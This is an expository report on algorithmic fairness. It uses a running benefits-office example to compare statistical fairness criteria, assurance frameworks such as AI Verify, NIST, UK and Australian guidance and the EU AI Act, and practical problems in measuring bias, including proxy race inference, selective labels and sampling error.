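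A scoring system can satisfy calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's argument, and still treat people badly. If the benefits office ignored everything except a claimant's group, and gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.4, the office would then investigate everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such a scheme to redlining, the illegal practice in which American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode can produce scores that are calibrated by race and still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. Hedden himself says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

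Calibration may not give scores the equal meaning that its defenders value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Hu (2025) that a score can be calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, but cannot be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, a score of 7 might mean the same for women and men in general but something different for women over sixty.

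### What the criteria leave out

Some critics think the debate gives statistics too much importance. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems are about rates, and it takes a separate argument to show that any particular rate captures what people owe one another.

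Several philosophers have tried to supply that argument. Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires an organisation to care equally about each group, and they look for signs of unequal care in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants and about three for every four among white defendants, so on this view Northpointe would have needed to explain the difference. The benefits office makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, which suggests equal care. However, the ratio of the false positive *rate* to the false negative *rate* is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, which no longer suggests equal care.

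Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without placing an unreasonable burden on the advantaged group. They argue that an organisation that uses such a model reinforces an existing injustice. Applying this test takes more judgement than comparing rates, because the assessor has to decide which groups are disadvantaged and which burdens are reasonable. Unlike the formulas, the test also explains why a gap between black and white defendants troubles people more than the same gap between people in two rooms.

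In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara raises the related concern that a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates come out equal. Ferrara proposes testing explanations of the model's decisions instead of the decisions themselves. If a second model can predict people's group from the explanations alone, the first model is treating the groups differently. Ferrara also criticises judging each prediction in isolation. A navigation app that sends pedestrians along the fastest streets may deprive shops in another neighbourhood of customers, although no individual prediction was unfair.

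Smola and Smola's main theorem implies that a longer list of criteria would not fill these gaps. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, the average of some other quantity will also differ, however many comparisons the system passes. This holds even when base rates are equal, and it is a sound reason to distrust a certificate of fairness based on passing five tests. But the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a violation of some criterion, and many such differences are harmless, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. For example, men and women differ in average height, but nobody would call a loan model unfair because of that.

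The structural critics and the mathematicians agree that the remedy may lie outside the model. Hedden suggests changing how an organisation acts on predictions, or the social conditions behind them, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends tackling the causes of unequal base rates. At the benefits office, if group A makes more errors because the form is badly translated, a better translation might lower its base rate to 20%. If the system still found 80% of errors in each group, and 80% of its flags were correct, it would wrongly flag 5% of correct claims in both groups and meet all the group criteria for flags at once.

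## How assurance frameworks define fairness and turn it into checks

Because the statistical criteria for fairness conflict, an assurance framework must either set one criterion for everybody or leave the choice to others. Governments and standards bodies have mostly left it to the organisation that builds or uses the system. Their frameworks state fairness as a short principle, then list steps for choosing a measure, testing the system and recording the result. An assessor can check that the organisation took those steps, but the frameworks usually set no threshold at which a system counts as unfair.

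### From principle to evidence in AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify sets out every step between the principle and the evidence. Two government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's online overview, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, dates the latest update to 29 May 2025. That update extended the framework from "traditional" AI, such as a model that classifies claims, to generative AI, which produces text or images.

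The *AI Verify Testing Framework* is a checklist covering eleven principles, with fairness seventh. Each principle has several outcomes that the organisation should achieve. Each outcome has at least one process, a step towards achieving it, and each process has a form of evidence that would show the step was taken. Whoever fills in the checklist marks each process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Developers, internal compliance teams and external auditors can all use the same checklist.

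For fairness, the chain begins like this:

1. **Principle:** AI "should not result in unintended and inappropriate discrimination against individuals or groups".
2. **Outcome 7.1:** the owner of the system measures the fairness of the model's predictions against the "ground truth", meaning what really happened.
3. **Process:** the owner decides on a fairness metric for a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and measures how far error rates differ between groups.
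4. **Evidence:** the owner keeps the results from a testing tool, such as AI Verify's own software.

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example completes this check, and its evidence is a printout showing a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The office can mark the process "Yes" because the check is only about whether it measured the gap. AI Verify has no pass mark for any fairness metric. An assessor who sees a column of "Yes" answers knows that the office says it ran the tests and kept the records, but has to read those records to learn the results.

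AI Verify describes fairness as avoiding unfair bias "based on the intended definition of fairness". The system's owner supplies that definition, so the tests compare the system with its owner's intentions. The principle also refers to "unintended" discrimination. Read literally, it does not cover an owner who discriminates on purpose, although equality law does.

### The eleven fairness outcomes

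| Outcome | What the owner does | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Measures differences in error rates between groups, using a metric the owner chooses | Traditional |
| 7.2 | Runs benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) | Generative |
| 7.3 | Carries out a counterfactual fairness assessment | Traditional |
| 7.4 | Monitors changes in fairness metrics over the system's life | Both |
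| 7.5 | Documents a strategy for selecting metrics | Traditional |
| 7.6 | Identifies sensitive features, and the privileged and unprivileged groups | Traditional |
| 7.7 | Consults affected communities on the right definition of fairness | Traditional |
| 7.8 | Tests whether the training data represents the system's end users | Both |
| 7.9 | Monitors breaches of fairness thresholds, and actual harms, after deployment | Both |
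| 7.10 | Monitors metrics on the latest data | Both |
| 7.11 | Adjusts training data in which minorities are scarce | Both |

The numbering does not follow the order of the work. An owner has to know which groups to compare (7.6), and ideally what those groups think (7.7), before choosing a metric (7.5) and calculating it (7.1).

The owner defines sensitive features in line with legislation and "corporate values". AI Verify gives religion, nationality, birthplace, gender and race as examples, and refers owners to national rules such as Singapore's guidelines on fair employment and the UK's Equality Act. An owner who copied only these examples would omit age and disability, which the Equality Act protects.

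AI Verify suggests consulting representatives of groups such as elderly or disabled people "where feasible". The evidence is a record that the consultation took place. A system's owner could therefore hear that claimants care most about pointless investigations, choose a metric that does not measure them, and still mark the process "Yes".

AI Verify gives ten example metrics for systems that sort people into classes. Two of them, equal parity and disparate impact, compare how many people the system selects from each group. The other eight each require one rate to be equal across groups. These rates form four pairs, each adding up to 100%: true positive and false negative, true negative and false positive, positive predictive value and false discovery, and negative predictive value and false omission. The last pair gives the shares of unflagged people whom the system was right and wrong not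 to flag. If one rate in a pair is equal across groups, the other must be too, so the ten metrics amount to six different comparisons.

The choice of metric within a pair still matters when the groups' rates are not exactly equal. Suppose a system finds 95% of errors in one group and 90% in another. An owner who compares true positive rates can report that the lower rate is about 95% of the higher one, but an owner who compares false negative rates must report that the system misses errors twice as often in the second group.

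AI Verify also lists two metrics for systems that predict a number. One compares the average absolute error between groups, and the other compares the average squared error. Both ignore the direction of the error, so neither would show a difference between women and men if a model set every woman's salary £2,000 too low and every man's £2,000 too high.

Outcome 7.3 covers "within-group fairness (also known as individual fairness)", but the process it sets out is a counterfactual assessment. Researchers treat individual fairness and counterfactual fairness as separate criteria, so an assessor needs to check what the system's owner did. An owner can easily change the entry for sex in each record and rerun the model, but this test misses bias that enters through other data, such as part-time hours.

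Under outcome 7.8, the training data should represent the model's end users. In the benefits office, the end users are arguably the staff, but the data needs to represent the claimants, so an assessor should read the check as covering everyone the system judges. For groups with few records, outcome 7.11 suggests repeating their records, removing some of the majority's, or generating synthetic ones. None of these methods corrects a wrong label. If the office has missed many of group B's errors, copying that group's records also copies the wrong labels.

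**Monitoring.** Three outcomes (7.4, 7.9 and 7.10) continue to apply after deployment. The evidence for 7.9 includes feedback from the people affected and, "if feasible", an offer of redress. It also includes records of when a metric crossed its threshold, although no fairness check requires the owner to set one. An assessor should ask for the threshold and the date the owner set it.

Ten of the eleven outcomes apply to traditional AI but only six apply to generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's own overview lists six fairness checks. Five outcomes apply only to traditional AI, including those on comparing errors between groups, selecting metrics, choosing sensitive features and consultation. As a result, the checklist requires the owner of a generative system to monitor fairness metrics, but not to select them or name the groups they compare. An employer that uses a chatbot to sift job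 applications is using it as a classifier, so it would be sensible to apply the traditional checks as well.

### Choosing a metric with a decision tree

AI Verify recommends that owners select a metric with a fairness decision tree, either its own or the one from Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for bias audits that began at the University of Chicago. With either tree, the owner answers a series of questions about how the system will be used instead of a question about statistics. The benefits office could work through the Aequitas tree as follows.

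The office first decides whether to assess fairness by representation or by the system's errors. If it chose representation, it would then decide between flagging the same number of people in each group, which Aequitas calls equal parity, and flagging the same proportion. It chooses the system's errors because it wants to investigate claims that contain mistakes.

Next, the office decides whether a flag is punitive (it could hurt the person) or assistive (it could help them). It chooses punitive because an investigation is a burden. The fairness check therefore focuses on false positives, since a wrong punitive flag does more harm than a missed one.

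The office must then decide whom it most wants to treat equally. It has three options, and its figures give a different result for each.

| Whom the office wants to treat equally | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 10% | 4% |
| Claimants it investigates | False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| Claimants whose claims are correct | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

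The office passes if it chooses the claimants it investigates and fails otherwise. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about the same choice over COMPAS.

Even the question about punishment and help leaves some room for interpretation. If the office describes an investigation as a service that corrects mistakes before claimants run up debts, a flag becomes assistive, and the office should worry about the people it misses. It misses 20% of errors in both groups, so it would pass a check on false negative rates by changing only how it describes an investigation.

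A decision tree for choosing fairness metrics is still useful because it steers a careful owner away from irrelevant metrics and leaves a record of answers that an assessor can challenge. For example, an assessor can ask claimants whether they experience an investigation as help, even if the assessor may not be able to argue that predictive parity is the wrong criterion in general.

### British guidance and the technical standards

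The UK's fairness principle is broader than Singapore's because it also covers legal rights and market outcomes. The UK government leaves existing regulators to interpret the principle in their own sectors, so a financial regulator and an employment regulator may require different things. Its guidance then links a bias audit to four kinds of technical standard, each of which answers a different question:

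- **Foundational and terminological standards:** what do "bias" and "fairness" mean here, and what is the auditor trying to measure? The guidance cites IEEE 7003, from an international engineering association, and ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report that separates bias from fairness.
- **Process, management and governance standards:** what processes does the organisation have to support fair innovation? The examples are ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which concern how an organisation manages AI and its risks.
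- **Measurement and test methods:** which methods and metrics is the auditor using? The guidance cites TR 24027 again, with ISO/IEC TS 12791, a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning.
- **Product and performance requirements:** what result is acceptable, and is some bias acceptable? The guidance again cites TR 24027 and TS 12791.

An auditor who follows the guidance's references to TR 24027 and TS 12791 will find vocabulary, metrics and techniques, but will still need someone to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The guidance describes product and performance requirements as standards that set specific criteria and thresholds. However, TR 24027 does not define fairness, and ISO publishes technical reports to inform readers, not to impose requirements. TS 12791 is mainly about ways to reduce bias.

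*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) is a newer British framework for government departments that build or buy AI systems. It defines fairness as "mitigation of unwanted bias" and assesses it through bias audits, tests for skewed data, and a check of outcomes against equality law.

The framework includes sample entries for test reports at each stage of a project. One lists false negative rates of 5% for one group and 9% for another. In another, a system passes because no significant disparity exceeds 3%, and a later annual audit finds differences within 2%. These figures illustrate how a team might write up its results and are not official limits.

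If a disparity remains after the team has tried to reduce it, Boban recommends that technical, policy and legal staff review the results and that someone consciously sign off on the remaining gap and explain why. This is a stronger check than a record that testing took place, because someone has to justify accepting the gap and a later assessor can disagree with that justification.

### NIST and the three categories of bias

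The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader view of where unfairness comes from. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists "fair, with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The word "managed" implies that an organisation can control harmful bias without removing all of it.

NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, divides bias into three categories:

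- **Systemic bias** comes from an organisation's norms and practices, or from the wider society, and can enter a system through its data. The benefits office has this problem if it has always examined group A more closely.
- **Computational and statistical bias** often stems from samples that do not represent the population. A model trained on very few of group B's claims may make more mistakes about that group.
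- **Human-cognitive bias** affects how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. A loan officer who double-checks refusals for only one group may have this bias.

All three can arise without prejudice or intention to discriminate, so an organisation cannot defend its system just by showing that its staff meant well.

The playbook then sets out a fairness assessment, in which the organisation identifies the kinds of harm the system might cause, such as denying people an opportunity, stereotyping them, or serving some worse than others. It also identifies the groups at risk, including people who belong to more than one, such as older disabled women. It measures the harm with a general metric such as equalised odds, if one is suitable, and with context-specific metrics designed with the affected communities. Finally, it looks for differences that matter in that context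 and examines smaller groups more closely.

NIST intends these steps for computational and statistical bias. For the other two categories, it recommends impact assessments, diverse teams and help from experts in how people use technology. A complete table of error rates can therefore leave those two categories largely unexamined. In the benefits office, the table would cover the model's flags but not what investigators did with them.

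The organisation sets its own acceptable level of difference, taking account of the law, ethical standards, its internal policies and its "business requirements". It also decides in advance what to do if a gap grows too large. NIST also suggests documenting the metrics the organisation considered but did not use. An assessor could then see whether the benefits office had looked at false positive rates before settling on predictive parity.

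This guidance is about to change. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI stands for super intelligence). A contract or policy that relies on NIST's account of fairness should therefore specify the version.

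### Australia's impact assessment tool

The Australian Government's *Fairness*, guidance for public bodies completing an AI impact assessment, warns that definitions of fairness sometimes conflict. It distinguishes individual fairness from group fairness, which it describes as similar outcomes across groups. The public body then records the definition it adopted, how it balanced competing priorities, and why the definition suits the use.

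That definition determines the metric. The public body confirms that it has suitable data and may lawfully use it, sets measurable acceptance criteria, and plans how to monitor them. The plan should include a way to correct the system or safely switch it off if it fails to meet the criteria. AI Verify's fairness checks don't include an equivalent instruction to stop using a system.

The Australian guidance also covers unfairness that parity metrics would miss. In its example, a chatbot provides information about social security, but vulnerable people may find it harder to get the technology they need to use it. A test could find the chatbot's answers equally good for every group, because the data would not include people who couldn't use it. The guidance therefore recommends user testing, expert review and consultation alongside metrics. It also requires the definition of fairness to respect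 procedural fairness, the legal principle that people should be able to understand and challenge a decision.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make fairness checks a legal duty for some systems. It classes many systems used in employment, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a European Commission consultation on the questionnaire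 these deployers would complete.

The Act does not name a fairness metric. It leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

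The EU postponed the duties in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because standards were missing. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, which the standards bodies opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains how it would work. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and sets its error tolerance before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. It has to show that the system is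 acceptable, so a weak or inconclusive test should not count in the provider's favour.

The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For the benefits office, testing whom the system flags would be compulsory, while testing whether investigators treat flagged claimants from both groups alike would be optional.

Equality law already applies while companies wait for the standard. Napolitano describes 2025 rulings by the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator that Facebook delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are designed to show an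 advertisement to the people most interested in it. Both bodies ruled without a harmonised standard or an official fairness metric.

### Whether owners should choose the metric

Across the frameworks, the most consistent feature is the lack of a general threshold.

| Framework | Definition of fairness | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Verify Testing Framework* | No unintended and inappropriate discrimination | Test results and internal documents | None | System owner |
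| UK government principle | No undermining of legal rights, unfair discrimination or unfair market outcomes | Depends on the regulator | None | Regulators, sector by sector |
| Boban | Mitigation of unwanted bias | Bias audits, data tests, and a rationale for any remaining gap | Examples only | Department |
| NIST | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Suggested measurements and records | Organisation sets its own | Organisation |
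| Australian Government | No unfair discrimination; inclusive and accessible | Written definition, metrics and qualitative review | Public body sets its own | Public body |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Deliberately leaves fairness undefined | None required | None | Reader |
| IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Concerned with bias more than fairness | Depends on the audit that uses them | No general figure | Organisation or its auditor |
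| Draft prEN 18283, as Napolitano describes it | Depends on the metric chosen for each risk | Bias profile and tests of data and output | Provider sets it before testing | Provider |

Napolitano objects that this arrangement leaves companies to decide what is fair. Under the AI Act, people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or how large a gap it considers acceptable. Providers share the bias profile only with the authorities. Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and welfare also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. In the Facebook case, the discrimination was discovered only because a campaign group, Global Witness, investigated.

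The benefits office shows how easily an owner could exploit this freedom. Its system fails six of the ten classification metrics that AI Verify lists and passes four: parity in true positive rate, false negative rate, positive predictive value and false discovery rate. After seeing these results, the office could pick any of the four and justify the choice credibly without falsifying anything, since finding errors equally well and making flags equally reliable are both reasonable aims.

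Defenders of the frameworks can reply that no single metric suits every use. A law that required demographic parity everywhere would force a breast cancer screening programme to flag men and women at the same rate. Nor could a law require all the criteria at once, because the impossibility results show that a system generally can't meet them all. The people who run a system also tend to know more about the consequences of its mistakes than a committee writing a standard for every industry.

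This is a good argument against one universal metric, but it doesn't follow that the owner should choose alone. A regulator can choose a metric for one use at a time, as American regulators did for hiring with the four-fifths rule. But a regulator may choose badly and take years to correct the mistake. The process of writing standards is also not obviously more open than a company's own deliberations. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to make that process more transparent.

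Fixing the metric and tolerance before testing, as prEN 18283 would require, prevents an owner from choosing whichever metric gives the best result. This works well for a new system but less well for one already in use, because the owner may have watched its error rates for years and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a provider ran an informal test first. Recording rejected metrics, as NIST suggests, helps if the record is honest and someone outside the organisation reads it.

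A simpler safeguard would be to publish the counts behind the metric. If the benefits office released the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group, anyone could calculate all ten of AI Verify's classification metrics and see which ones the office had left out. ProPublica's published counts allow the same calculations for COMPAS. The owner could still choose the metric it thought right for the use, but would have to defend that choice to people who could see the alternatives. However, counts for very small groups might identify individuals, and mistakes in the records would carry over into every metric.

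## Measuring the fairness of a system in use

Publishing the counts for each group would let outsiders check an owner's choice of metric, but the data needed for those counts is often missing. Many deployers never record which group a person belongs to, and few learn what would have happened to the people their system turned away. A mistake about group membership or these outcomes can distort any metric that depends on it.

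### Scores, flags and final decisions

An assessor can measure fairness in the model's scores, in the flags that the threshold produces, or in the decisions that staff make after seeing the flags. The results can differ a good deal.

In the benefits office, the system wrongly flags 100 of group A's 500 correct claims and 40 of group B's 800, so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Suppose caseworkers read each flagged claim before anyone opens an investigation. If they dismiss 60 of the wrong flags in group A and 4 in group B, the office wrongly investigates 8% of correct claims in group A and 4.5% in group B, so a test of the flags alone would exaggerate the gap. If they instead dismiss 10 in group A and 30 in group B, the rates are 18% and 1.25%. Correct claims are then about 14 times as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B but only four times as likely to be flagged,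 so a test of the flags alone would understate the gap.

The right measurement depends on whose claim the assessor is checking. A vendor can answer for its model's scores, but each customer may set a different threshold. A deployer answers for the final decisions, since those are what people experience. Measuring scores, flags and staff decisions also helps to locate the cause of a gap, if the deployer's log records the score, threshold, model version, flag and staff decision separately. Staff decisions are the hardest to assess. Vadlamani and colleagues write that there are no good benchmarks for how people interpret and act on a model's output, and that it is unclear where an auditor should start.

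### Access to the records and the model

An assessor usually learns most from the deployer's log, with one row for each person, which can be used to recalculate any metric, try other groupings and look for odd records. A deployer worried about privacy or trade secrets may instead run the analysis itself and share the totals, or remove details from the records before sharing them.

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They compared three levels of access: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Although the auditor only had to estimate gaps between groups, which is about as simple as an audit can be, common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the error. Synthetic data (artificial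 records that imitate real ones) carries a particular risk because generating it can remove statistical outliers, who are more likely to come from minorities.

Privacy protection can distort totals less than it distorts individual records. Using a technique called differential privacy, the deployer can add random noise to each cell of the confusion matrix, which limits what anyone can learn about a particular person. An error of three or four people has little effect on a cell of 400, but it could make a cell of eight unusable. But an assessor who receives only totals has to trust that the deployer counted the right people, and can't examine a group that the deployer left out.

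One study suggests that an assessor who cannot see a model's internals should ask for more records instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps in demographic parity. They then trained other neural networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries, with access ranging from the classifier's predictions alone to its internal layers. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Deeper access was decisive for a different task, detecting whether a developer had manipulated its answers. The classifiers had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the result may not hold for a tool that reads CVs.

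An assessor needs no arrangement with the deployer to test a system that accepts applications from the public. The usual method is to submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a first name that suggests a man or a woman. Suppose an assessor sends 500 pairs to a hiring tool, which treats both versions alike in 460 pairs, shortlists only the man in 28 and only the woman in 12. The man's advantage is 16 in 500, or 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the assessor had instead used 500 unrelated men and 500 unrelated women, and the tool had shortlisted about 40% of them, the margin would be about 6 points, because differences between the applicants would add noise.

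This precision applies only to the effect of the name, not to bias through other details. Because the applicants are invented, their selection rates may differ from those of the employer's real applicants, and they have no true outcomes from which to calculate error rates. Sending invented claims to a benefits office might also be illegal.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to learn someone's ethnicity, religion or disability is to ask. Some people will decline, particularly if they suspect the answer could count against them. Without their answers, it can be unclear even which group fares worse.

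Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 800 state their sex. The employer selects 200 of the 400 men who answered and 160 of the 400 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. It also selects 80 of the 200 people who did not answer. If those 80 were all men and the 120 not selected were all women, the selection rate for men would be 28 points higher overall. If the 80 were all women and the 120 all men, the rate for women would be 12 points higher. Both extremes are unlikely, but the records are consistent with either. Researchers have also computed bounds for bias audits in New York.

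People may answer more frankly in a survey that is separate from the application. However, a survey gives the assessor fewer people to compare, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. If the survey is so anonymous that nobody can connect the replies to the decisions, the assessor can learn who applied but not whom the system selected.

Another body, such as a health service, may already hold the information needed to measure fairness. Linking its records to the deployer's avoids asking people again, but it will miss some people and match others to the wrong records, as happened in about 4% of ProPublica's matches. People who have recently moved, married or arrived in the country are probably easier to miss, so the errors may affect some groups more than others.

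When none of these methods is possible, assessors often infer a person's group. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording it, except for mortgages. Regulators have therefore relied on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually taken from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum covers every group, so the probabilities add up to 1.

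In a hypothetical country with only black and white residents, 60% of people with a certain surname are black. One area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone in that area with that surname has a 27% chance of being black (0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4)). If the area's two shares were reversed, the chance would be 86%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, which is often false, partly because relatives tend to live near one another.

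Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Assigning each voter to the most probable group was correct 81% of the time, but it labelled 32% of black voters as white and only 7% of white voters as black. The 73.9% accuracy the paper reports for black voters is the share of people labelled black who were black. The method correctly identified 65% of black voters.

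Random errors of this kind would mix the groups together and make gaps look smaller. Xin and colleagues tested this by assigning each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. When race was self-reported, black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Random errors alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it grew to $3.42. The errors weren't random because inferred race depended partly on where voters lived. The method makes more mistakes in racially homogeneous areas, where it tends to assign people to the local majority, and premiums vary by area too. For Asian voters the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77, so an assessor can't assume that inference always errs in the same direction.

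*STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG, reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% for Florida voters and often classifies minority residents of affluent areas as white. It also cites research by Greenwald and colleagues in which such errors biased measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

An assessor who has to use inferred race can at least avoid false precision by reporting a range of gaps instead of a single figure. Xin and colleagues describe a method from Kallus and colleagues for calculating the full range consistent with the data. The deployer could also ask a random sample of people for their race and use the answers to check how often, and for whom, the inference is wrong.

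### EU rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. The AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that score applications for public permits, can also restrict people's rights.

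The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can use the data, under strict and documented controls.
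- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

On a plain reading, the condition on other parties makes it difficult to give an outside auditor individual records that include ethnicity. The deployer may have to run the auditor's analysis itself and return the totals, so the auditor would have to trust the deployer's count. The deletion rule suits a single test better than continuous monitoring. A deployer that corrects a bias and deletes the ethnicity data will need to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned.

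Article 4a does not require deployers to test, or anyone to test systems outside the high-risk class. However, it makes it harder for a deployer to argue that data protection law prevented testing.

The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary". *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European network of digital rights groups EDRi, still lists special category data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

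### Outcomes that nobody observes

A deployer often learns the outcomes only for the people it selected. An employer finds out how well its recruits work but not how the rejected candidates would have done, and the benefits office discovers errors only in the claims it investigates. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, it does not affect demographic parity, which is calculated without outcomes. The office can also measure predictive parity if it investigates every flagged claim. But it cannot calculate true positive rates or false positive rates, because it doesn't know how many errors are in the claims it didn't investigate.

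Calculating the rates from investigated claims alone would be misleading. The system flagged all of those claims, so it would appear to catch 100% of errors in both groups.

The office can solve the problem by also investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose it picks 100 from each group. Group A has 500 unflagged claims, and the sample contains 20 errors, which suggests that the system missed about 100 errors in that group. Group B has 800 unflagged claims, and the sample contains 5 errors, which suggests that the system missed about 40. Investigators have already confirmed 400 errors among group A's flagged claims and 160 among group B's, so the estimated true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

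Allowing for chance, the estimated rate lies between about 74% and 86% in group A, and between about 64% and 90% in group B. Group B's range is wider because each error in its sample represents eight unflagged claims, compared with five in group A. The office should hide from investigators which claims came from the random sample, in case they examine those less carefully. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions has used a control group to assess one of its welfare fraud models.

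Using a control sample means investigating some people with correct claims whom the system would have spared, and a bank that lends to a random sample of rejected applicants will lose money on some of them. Nobody should release dangerous prisoners at random to test a risk score. In such cases an assessor can train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, which is one of the options that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers. But that model learns from the people the deployer selected, who may differ from the others in ways the data does not record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for determining what can still be inferred from the observed outcomes about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

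Testing a model against past human decisions measures its agreement with the people who made them, so the test cannot detect a prejudice that the model learned from those decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women were equally well qualified for a job, and recruiters hired 80 of the men and 40 of the women. A model that copies the recruiters exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes when measured against their decisions. Measured against the candidates' qualifications, its rates would be 80% for men and 40% for women.

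### How certain a measured gap is

Even with perfect records, a gap between two groups may be partly luck. If a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n₁ + 0.4 × 0.6 / n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 100 people in each, the gap is 10 points, plus or minus about 14. The data is then compatible with anything from a 4-point gap in the other direction to a 24-point gap in this one. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 4 points, so there is almost certainly a real gap of between 6 and 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

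The size of the smaller group largely determines the margin of error. If an employer has 1,900 applicants from one group and 100 from the other, the margin is about 10 percentage points. Measuring error rates takes even more data because each rate is calculated from only part of a group. If 2% of 1,000 claims contain an error, the true positive rate is based on just 20 claims.

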